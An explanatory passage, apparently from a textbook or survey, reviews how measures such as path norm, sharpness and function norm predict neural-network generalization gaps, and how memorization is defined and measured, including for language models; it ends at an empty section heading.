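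The problem may be milder in practice because many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. With *ab* fixed at 1, $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal, so weight decay pushes the neuron toward *a* = *b* = 1. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that this is why the weight norm can work well for some groups of networks. They also note that pushing the weight norm down during training often improves test performance, but that it doesn't follow that, of two finished networks, the one with the smaller norm generalizes better.

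This rescaling doesn't change the path norm, but some other changes do, even when they don't affect which classes the network predicts. For example, multiplying only the last layer of a classifier by 10 makes its scores, margins and path norm ten times larger, but it still picks the same classes. Because the path norm and margins grow by the same factor, researchers often divide one by the other.

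### Kendall's tau, one setting at a time

Kendall's tau measures how well a quantity ranks networks by their generalization gaps. Suppose four networks have gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and a measure gives them the values 1, 3, 2 and 5. The measure puts five of the six pairs of networks in the right order and one (the 3 and the 2) in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order.

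A measure can get a relatively high tau over a large mixed collection of networks by tracking only their depth. In the networks that Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, deeper networks usually had smaller generalization gaps. They calculated that a "measure" that reported only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would get a tau of 0.362, which is higher than most of the published measures they tested.

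They therefore also computed tau in groups of three networks that differed only in one setting, such as learning rate. They averaged tau over the groups for each setting and then over the seven settings they varied. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 because it cannot rank networks that differ only in one of the other six settings.

This correlation doesn't establish causation. A higher learning rate might lower the measure and the gap separately, as age raises both shoe size and reading ability in children. Within a group of three networks that differ only in learning rate, the correlation would look the same whether or not the measure affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues call their score only a small step toward finding causes.

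### More than 40 measures on 10,000 networks

The seven settings were batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates), dropout (how often training switches off random units), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). Jiang and colleagues tried three values of each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on photographs of house numbers, which brought the total above 10,000.

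They stopped training each network when its log loss reached 0.01, instead of after a fixed number of passes over the data. With a fixed number of passes, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted a good part of the generalization gap. Because of the rescaling problem, they also merged the batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network, into the neighboring weights before computing any of the measures.

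The table shows some of the results. A positive number means that networks with higher values of a measure tended to have larger generalization gaps, as theory predicts for all of these measures.

| Measure | Tau over all networks | Average, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
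| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Noise in the updates at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The bound in the top row multiplies the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most by which it can lengthen an input. The bound's ranking of the networks was negatively correlated with the correct ranking for each of the seven settings. This can happen because, for example, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the spectral bound, the weight norm and the distance from the starting weights. A bound that grows with these quantities therefore increases as dropout shrinks the gap.

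The best measure was based on the largest change to the weights, in proportion to their size, that kept the training error at 10% or less. Networks that tolerated only small changes tended to have larger generalization gaps. When the networks being compared differed in one setting at a time, the measure's average score of 0.516 beat that of a baseline made by adding noise to the true gap. Over all networks, it scored 0.484 and the baseline scored 0.714.

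These scores also depend on which settings Jiang and colleagues chose to vary. The path norm averaged 0.311 largely because it scored 0.934 for depth. The Fisher–Rao norm, a relative of the path norm, averaged only 0.154 because it scored −0.553 for depth, which means it tended to rank networks of different depths in the wrong order. Over the other six settings, the Fisher–Rao norm has the higher average, 0.272 against 0.207 for the path norm. The correlations therefore describe only the networks chosen for the sweep. These were fairly small convolutional image classifiers, which, as Jiang and colleagues say, do not reflect the models used in production.

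### What an average can hide

One of the measures in the sweep combined sharpness and the weight norm as a PAC-Bayes bound does. Its average score was 0.398, the second best among the sharpness measures. For networks that differed only in dropout it scored −0.359, so it ranked most of those pairs in the wrong order.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that the methods of Jiang and colleagues can hide both failures and successes, and that we should judge a measure by its distributional robustness, meaning how well it holds up across conditions, including the least favorable. Suppose measure A orders 75% of pairs of networks correctly whichever setting changes, while measure B orders all of them correctly for six settings and none for the seventh. B has the better average, about 86%, but a developer who relies on it when adjusting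 the seventh setting will make the wrong choice every time.

If sharpness were the reason networks fail to generalize, it should track the generalization gap no matter which setting made the network sharper, so one clear reversal is strong evidence against that explanation. Sharpness might still be useful as a rule of thumb for choosing a learning rate.

### A competition to predict the gap

The sweep led to a competition at NeurIPS 2020, and *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. Contestants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The program had about five minutes per network, with no test data or internet access.

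| Task | Stage | Networks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public examples | VGG-like (stacked convolutions, then dense layers) | CIFAR-10 |
| 2 | Public examples | Network-in-network (convolutions with few weights) | House numbers |
| 4 | Leaderboard | Convolutional, with batch normalization | CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10 |
| 5 | Leaderboard | Convolutional, without batch normalization | CINIC-10 |
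| 6 | Final | Network-in-network | 102 kinds of flowers |
| 7 | Final | Network-in-network with extra dense layers | 37 breeds of cats and dogs |
| 8 | Final | VGG-like | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) |
| 9 | Final | Network-in-network | CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops |

The competition's organizers trained nearly all the networks to fit their training data almost perfectly. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that ranking the networks by generalization gap therefore amounted to ranking them by test accuracy. Test accuracy could differ by up to 20 points between two networks with the same architecture. The organizers hid the final tasks and let each team submit to them only once, to keep contestants from tuning their programs to those tasks.

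The organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information instead of tau. For every pair of networks, they compared which one the measure ranked higher with which one had the larger gap. The score is the share of the uncertainty about which gap is larger that the measure's ranking removes, given up to two of the networks' settings. They took the minimum over the choices of settings so that a measure could not score well merely by detecting, say, depth. If the two orders are equally common, a measure that ranks 75% of pairs correctly scores about 0.19. In the 2019 sweep, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, which corresponds to roughly 64%.

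This score ignores direction, so a measure that gets every pair backwards removes all the uncertainty, just as a perfect one does. That is why the spectral bound ranked ahead of every other norm on this score in the 2019 sweep by Jiang and colleagues.

According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the winning team used the networks' internal representations, the values their hidden layers compute for the training images. The team also modified margins measured in the hidden layers. The organizers later released the networks, and other researchers tried their own measures on them. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) scored networks by how they responded to disturbances at different layers.

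One later group generated synthetic images and used each network's accuracy on them to predict how well it would generalize. This method, which is close to a held-out test with artificial data, worked very well. But as *Input margins can predict generalization too* points out, it doesn't link generalization to any property of the network.

The competition was a harder test than the 2019 sweep because a measure had to work on unfamiliar architectures and images. It did not test the fourth requirement, that values mean the same thing on different data sets, because the organizers ranked networks within each task and then averaged the scores. A measure could return 5 for every good flower classifier and 5,000 for every good clothes classifier without lowering its score.

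### Measures that change sign

In February 2026, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues extended the sweeps to distribution shift in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*. They trained networks in more than 10,000 configurations and evaluated over 40 measures. For three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the generalization gap on the ordinary test set and on artificially altered versions of the images. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, on two datasets with images from several sources, and tested it on a source it had not seen.

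On CIFAR-10, the sharpness measures mostly had the expected positive correlation with the gap, and the correlation was often stronger on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. Most norm and margin measures correlated negatively with the gap on both. For simple measures such as the training loss, the correlation often changed sign between ordinary and altered pictures. Some measures were weak on the ordinary test set but useful on the altered one, including calibration error, which compares how confident a network is with how often it is right.

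Sharpness was also among the strongest predictors for the fine-tuned networks, but in the opposite direction, with sharper networks having smaller gaps. Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already sits in a broad flat region, and that adapting to a task may require moving into a narrower valley inside it. The experiment can't confirm this because the CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning runs differed in architecture, data, type of shift and training method. Fine-tuning a set of networks and training the same ones from scratch on the same images would separate these factors.

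Nakai and colleagues also departed from the 2019 sweep by training every CIFAR-10 network for 100 passes over the data, whatever loss it reached, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. A network that has barely begun to fit its training data has low training accuracy and hence a small gap, so the measures may partly track how far training got. They propose experiments with a fixed training error as a next step. They also looked at the worst cases, as Dziugaite and colleagues had recommended, by changing one setting at a time and computing the share of network pairs that each measure put in the wrong order. When only the learning rate changed, most measures often got the order wrong, with or without a shift.

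### The same test error with a very different path norm

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of values, so it can miss very large changes in their size. In an October 2025 paper that also criticized compression bounds, Zhang and Louis made small changes to training that hardly affected test error and tracked how the measures changed. They trained a ResNet-50 on growing samples of Fashion-MNIST and plotted the path norm against the sample size.

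| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | About 100,000 on the smallest samples, falling steadily as they grew |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no steady direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Between 100,000 and 1,000,000, then falling by a factor of about 10,000 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each batch in the direction that lowers the loss, and Adam is a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. The optimizer change in the second row shifted the path norm by about six orders of magnitude on the smallest samples. The learning rate could even reverse a trend. As Zhang and Louis mislabeled more of the training images, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

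One cause they consider plausible is that scores keep drifting after a network has fitted its data. Log loss keeps falling as long as the scores for the right classes grow, so the weights can keep growing even though the network's answers no longer change. Adam tends to amplify this more than SGD with momentum does. In one run with Adam, the network reached 100% training accuracy at around the 114th pass over the data, and the path norm kept climbing after that. Dividing the path norm by the margin should cancel growth in the scores, but the result fluctuated about as much.

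They also proved that the weights of some networks can grow without changing the predictions. If normalization follows every trained layer, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged. Building on earlier work by others, they showed how to raise the learning rate exponentially so that the network computes the same function at every step as in ordinary training, but with larger weights. If ordinary training uses momentum 0.9 and no weight decay, the weights can grow by a ninth at every step, which makes them about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps as in the ordinary run. When Zhang and Louis tried such schedules on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed flat.

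Researchers compared measures by training three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then paired networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and computed the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair.

| Measure | Typical factor between networks with about the same test error |
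|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, original form | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The factors are medians over the six combinations of data set and architecture. The parameter count is the same for every network within a combination, so it is perfectly stable but uninformative, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. The last row looks worse than it is because multiplying 50 spectral norms together inflates the factor, much as squaring a measure squares its factor without changing the ranking. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, taking the 50th root of the product would reduce the factor from about 10²³ to about 3 and leave the ranking unchanged. It would matter more how these factors compare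 with the differences between good and bad networks, which the score doesn't take into account.

The choice of optimizer can affect how well a network generalizes, so a measure ought to react to it. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to large swings when the test error stays the same. They also found that the original PAC-Bayes measure was comparatively steady across training methods but varied too little across data sets. For the same architecture, it gave almost the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is far harder than MNIST, so it cannot meet the fourth requirement.

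### Counting functions instead of measuring weights

Zhang and Louis preferred a measure by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis that doesn't use the trained weights at all. Suppose we fill a network with random weights over and over, and let *P* be the probability that such an untrained network happens to give every training example its right label. This is the marginal likelihood of the data. It is always tiny, but it is much less tiny when the labels follow a pattern that the architecture favors. For two classes, *n* training examples and a network picked at random from those that fit all of them, the true error ε satisfies, with high probability,

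$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}$$

Here δ is the allowed chance of an unlucky training set and γ the allowed chance of an unlucky pick. With 10,000 examples, both chances set to 0.05, and *P* equal to $e^{-2000}$, the right-hand side is about 2,015/9,999, or 0.20, so the error is below about 18%. If the labels are coin tosses and every labeling is equally likely, *P* is $2^{-10000}$, the right-hand side is 0.69, and the bound is 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

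Such probabilities cannot be estimated by sampling random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide random networks resemble. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the bound correctly ranked the two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty and fell with more training data at about the right rate. They also tested it on MNIST with shuffled pixels.

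| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same shuffle for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Different shuffles for training and test images | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same shuffle for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Different shuffles for training and test images | 44–46% | 50.4% |

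A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't affect it. A ResNet relies on neighboring pixels, so the shuffle makes it perform worse. The bound reflected both results, whereas the ResNet's path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the training choices.

The ranges of test error in the ResNet rows come from different optimizers and stopping rules, but the bound is the same for all of them because it depends on the architecture and data set, not on how the network was trained. It therefore cannot help choose between two training runs of one architecture, and it fails the third requirement whenever the training method changes. It also does not account for feature learning, in which real networks change their internal representations during training, because the Gaussian process has no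 such step. Zhang and Louis present it as a calibration tool for other measures.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

A PAC-Bayes bound can be large because the loss rises when the weights move or because the divergence from the prior is large. Earlier work had linked the first to sharpness and the second to complexity, and proposed looking at both. But in the 2019 sweep, measures that merged the two into one number scored only 0.360 and 0.398, and removing the weight norm made little difference. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues suspected that merging them was the problem.

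They kept the two numbers apart and made a prediction only when both agreed. If one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller gap. Suppose four networks have these invented values:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

B is less sharp than C but more complex, so there is no prediction for that pair, only for the other five. B and C are both predicted to have a smaller gap than D, but neither does, so two of the five predictions are wrong and the contradiction rate is 40%. Random values would give about 50%.

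Cheng and colleagues paired four versions of sharpness with four of complexity and tested the pairs on image networks such as ResNet-18, VGG13 and a vision transformer. In each setting, they fixed the architecture, data and optimizer, varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept at least 24 networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

The size of the change to the weights mattered most. With infinitesimal changes, the kind described by the Hessian, and the weight norm as the measure of complexity, the contradiction rate for a ResNet-18 without batch normalization was 49.5%, no better than chance. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size instead reduced the rate to 3.4%. For a VGG13 without batch normalization, the rate fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. Whether the measure averaged over directions or used the worst one made much less difference.

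The best measure of complexity was one the researchers called the function norm. They ran each network on a fixed set of images, subtracted the average score from each image's scores, squared the results, added them up and took the square root. For example, an image with scores of 5, 1 and 0 has differences of 3, −1 and −2, which add 14 to the sum. Because the function norm depends only on the network's outputs, reparameterizing the network doesn't change it. Its advantage over the weight norm was clearest when they pooled networks from different settings. The table gives contradiction rates with sharpness measured by large random changes.

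| Networks pooled across | Function norm | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| Architectures and optimizers | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| Architectures and data sets, smaller pool | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Architectures and data sets, larger pool | 2.7% | 30.7% |

This sweep comes closer than any other in this section to a measure that works across architectures and data sets at once. But its low rates are not directly comparable with the taus of the 2019 sweep, because they leave out every pair in which sharpness and complexity disagree, which would be half of all pairs if the two were unrelated.

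Part of the function norm's success may also come from Cheng and colleagues' use of log loss to define the gap. The gap in log loss can widen when a network only becomes more confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 3, for example, makes it more confident and triples its function norm. Networks with larger scores would then tend to have larger gaps in log loss even if they made no more mistakes on new images. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would show how much of the result remains.

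Sharpness measures depend on changes to a model's weights, so neither they nor the pair can be applied to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no weights. Nearly all the networks in these sweeps were small or medium-sized image classifiers, and Nakai and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results carry over to large transformers. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, the vision transformer was harder than most of the convolutional networks. With the function norm, the transformer's contradiction rate was 40.6% for the infinitesimal Hessian trace and 9.4% for large random changes.

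All sixteen pairs did poorly on only one kind of network, a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization. Its lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%, while the same architecture with batch normalization had a rate of 1.7%. Large changes to the weights, which had helped almost everywhere else, didn't help here when paired with the function norm. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the exception calls for a better way of measuring sharpness and complexity or for a third factor.

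## Experiments that change the training data

We can study a model by changing its training data, retraining it from scratch and seeing which answers change. If the answers change by more than they usually vary between training runs, we can attribute the difference to the changed examples. The method needs only a training procedure and the model's answers, so it works for any kind of model, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. Retraining is manageable for small image classifiers but takes far too much computation for large language models.

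### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and kept the images, networks and training settings the same. Although the images then carried no information about the labels, training still succeeded and took only a small constant factor longer.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
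|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. When they were trained on random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. Even on ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

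For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so any measure that depends only on a network's size, architecture or training method must give both runs the same value. Capacity alone, whether measured by the number of parameters or the VC dimension, therefore cannot explain why the network trained on true labels generalized. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a family can match random binary labels, cannot explain it either. For networks that fit random labels it is about 1, its maximum, which makes the resulting error bound useless.

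These networks can represent complicated functions, and training can find them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if training found only simple functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have been high. Regularization (techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions) does not explain the difference either. Weight decay and random cropping raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its success did not depend on them. Inception could still fit random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet could not.

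The experiment doesn't rule out measures that depend on the trained weights or on the labels, such as the PAC-Bayes divergence.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorized the random ones.

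### How many examples a network can fit

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many. But the proof constructs the weights directly, and ordinary training may not find them.

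Nakkiran and colleagues located the double descent peak using the largest number of examples that training can fit almost exactly, which avoids this problem. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* calls this number effective model complexity.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many training examples a network can fit perfectly. They trained a network on a small random sample and, if it got every example right, started again from new random weights with a larger sample. They stopped when the network still could not fit a sample after three more attempts with different random seeds. They also checked that each run had ended at a minimum of the loss, because a network that has not finished training would appear able to fit fewer examples than it really can. Most of their results come from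 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

With equal numbers of weights, convolutional networks fitted more examples than vision transformers or fully connected networks. Unlike fully connected networks, convolutional networks could fit more correctly labeled images than they had weights. Every type fitted far fewer images when the labels were random, but convolutional networks still fitted the most, so their advantage comes only partly from being better at recognizing images. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it can fit.

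A network can fit more examples with true labels than with random ones because it only has to memorize the labels it can't predict from patterns it has learned. Suppose a network can store 10,000 arbitrary labels. If the patterns it has learned give the right answer for 90% of new images, it has to store labels for only the other 10%, so it can fit about 100,000 correctly labeled images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated how many more examples each network could fit with true labels than with random ones, as a percentage. This percentage had a correlation of −0.93 with the generalization gap among convolutional networks and −0.87 among fully connected ones. The correlation may be strong because the comparison is close to a held-out test. Some of it may also come from size, since the networks within each type differed in size.

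Exact-fit capacity depends on the network, the training method and the data. Stochastic gradient descent fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent when the labels were correct, but not when they were random. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into larger ones made true labels easier to fit and random labels harder. Networks could fit more examples from tabular data sets than from image data sets, and more from MNIST than from ImageNet, so a capacity of 50,000 on one data set is not equivalent to the same capacity on another. A nearest-neighbor classifier has unlimited capacity as long as no two identical inputs have different labels, yet it may predict the labels of new examples quite well.

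### Leaving out one example

Experiments with random labels show that a network can memorize, but they don't identify which examples it memorizes in an ordinary data set. The leave-one-out definition of memorization, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, does. Suppose we train a classifier many times with a photograph of a bobsled in the training set, and 95% of the resulting models label it correctly. When we leave the photograph out, only 20% do. Its memorization score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An ordinary photograph that 99% of the models label correctly even when it is left out scores about 0.

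The score needs only a model's answers, so it meets the first two of the four requirements for a common measure. For a classifier that copies its nearest neighbor, an example scores 1 if its nearest neighbor among the other training examples has a different label, and 0 otherwise. The average score over a training set is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on left-out examples, which estimates the generalization gap. The average therefore has the same weaknesses as the gap, but the individual scores show which examples the gap comes from.

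Computing these scores separately for each example takes about 100 training runs per example to keep the random error below 0.1, so a data set of 50,000 examples would need about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use the same runs for every example. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. Any given image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200. If 2,660 of the 2,800 and 240 of the 1,200 classify the image correctly, its score is again 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, with a random error of only about 0.01. These scores describe training on 70% of the data, and they are probably somewhat higher than scores for the full data set because each image has fewer similar images in the training set.

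Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster than full retraining. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This found 38 images with a score of at least 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. The shortcut failed because the other layers stayed fixed and every image had already influenced them, so leaving an example out works only if it is absent from all of training.

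### Why memorizing can help

Feldman's theory assumes that the data include many rare types of example. Suppose 100 training examples resemble nothing else in the training set. Of these, 40 are the only members of rare but genuine types, and 60 have wrong labels. A learner cannot tell the two groups apart. If it memorizes all 100, it answers correctly whenever one of the 40 rare types comes up again, and the 60 wrong labels do little harm as long as few new inputs resemble the mislabeled examples. A learner that memorizes none avoids the 60 wrong labels but doesn't learn the 40 rare types.

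Feldman and Zhang tested the theory that memorization helps generalization by removing memorized images and retraining. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized images reduced accuracy more when removed even though they included mislabeled images and outliers. The difference is less than a point, so it gives the theory only modest support.

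The stronger evidence comes from pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these test images depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Memorizing these training images therefore helped the network generalize, but almost entirely on a few similar test images.

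Some of the benefit of memorization exists only because the test set overlaps with the training set. When the influence of a training image on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below this level, and most of those were visually similar images not from the same series.

The results did not depend much on the architecture. Four kinds of network memorized largely the same CIFAR-100 images, and differences in their scores closely tracked differences in their accuracy. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, later work on language tasks also supports Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how closely the theory's special setting resembles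 typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps by letting a model combine rare features it has memorized separately.

### Rules and facts in one model

Some tasks require memorization. English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule, but they have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, describe a setting that requires both rules and memorization and is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example is a list of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines the label for most examples. The remaining share ε, the "facts", have labels chosen at random with equal probability. The learner does not know which examples are facts.

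In training, this is the same as learning from partly random labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but the scoring is different. A good learner must apply the rule to new examples and also reproduce the coin-toss labels of the facts it has seen. A learner that has learned the rule perfectly and nothing else gets half of the facts right by chance.

A linear classifier cannot do both well. A penalty on large weights helps it find the rule but makes it forget facts, and no size of penalty gives reasonably low errors on both. Kernel regression, which predicts from a new example's similarity to each training example, does much better. Farné and colleagues show that with very many inputs, only two properties of the similarity function matter. One is the strength of its linear part, μ₁, which learns the rule. The other is the strength of its nonlinear part, μ⋆, which can store individual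 facts. With squared loss, a kernel can recall every fact and learn the rule as well as any kernel of this kind if

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

The ratio is 1.03 with 10% facts and 0.83 with 20%, so a data set with more facts needs a stronger nonlinear part. If the ratio is above the value for its data set, the kernel needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If the ratio is below that value, the kernel recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

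With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input, the best kernels with squared loss got 20.8% of new examples wrong, while the best possible learner would get 20.1% wrong. The difference grows with more data, because these kernels need four times as many examples to halve their error and the best possible learner needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network could match the best possible learner on the rule and still recall the facts.

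They also built a version from CIFAR-10, in which cats were +1, dogs were −1 and 1,228 pictures of cars had random labels. After training a network, they froze all but its last layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. The penalty that gave the best results on new cats and dogs also let a four-layer network reproduce every car's label. A network with random frozen layers got many of them wrong. However, the trained network's frozen layers had already been trained on the cars' labels, and Feldman and Zhang had found that most memorization takes place in those layers, so the perfect recall is less surprising. Farné and colleagues also varied the weight decay while training whole networks, with similar results. They don't claim that depth is the cause.

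### What counts as memorized by a language model

Leave-one-out scores can in principle be applied to language models. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines counterfactual memorization by replacing the share of right answers with any measure of how well the model does on a passage. But according to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), computing this takes a prohibitive amount of compute for large language models, and researchers have adopted several definitions that need less.

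Verbatim extraction counts a passage as memorized if the model reproduces it word for word. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) separates passages that the model completes exactly when prompted with their opening words from passages that it produces in response to any prompt. Membership inference uses the model's behavior to predict whether a passage was in the training data. The simplest version predicts that a passage was included if the model's loss on it is below a fixed cutoff. Compression tests measure how many fewer bits it takes to encode a passage using the model than using a reference model.

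These definitions can disagree about the same passage, as three invented cases show.

| Passage in the training data | Model reproduces it exactly | Loss below a typical cutoff | Result changes if this copy is left out | Fewer bits than with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 100, once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A famous speech, in thousands of copies | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the reference model doesn't know it |
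| Twenty random tokens, once, partly learned | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Twenty random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary take 312 bits to encode. If training lowers this to 200 bits, the model has stored about 112 bits, but its loss of 10 bits per token is still well above that of ordinary text. *TRAP* (2026) argues that all these definitions of memorization compare the probability that a model gives to a text with some reference, and differ only in the reference and the decision rule. *Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a way to adjust how much a model memorizes, uses several of these definitions and acknowledges that no single one captures memorization completely.

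The choice of reference can change the result a lot. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original.

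| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictable text can therefore explain about 24% of the short matches, which an experiment without unseen passages would have counted as memorized. At 50 tokens the problem almost disappears. Only one unseen passage matched, and it turned out to have a source in the training data.

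Cooper and colleagues then compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. For every stretch of 50 tokens, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it after the preceding 50. They counted a stretch as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any stretch in the newer book. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of a third book, *Killer Instinct*. They had to clean the newer books first because, for example, the one paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen.

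The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a thousand attempts per second, generating a passage with 95% probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Verbatim extraction therefore measures what a model can realistically reproduce, which may be a small part of what it has memorized.

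### Bits per parameter

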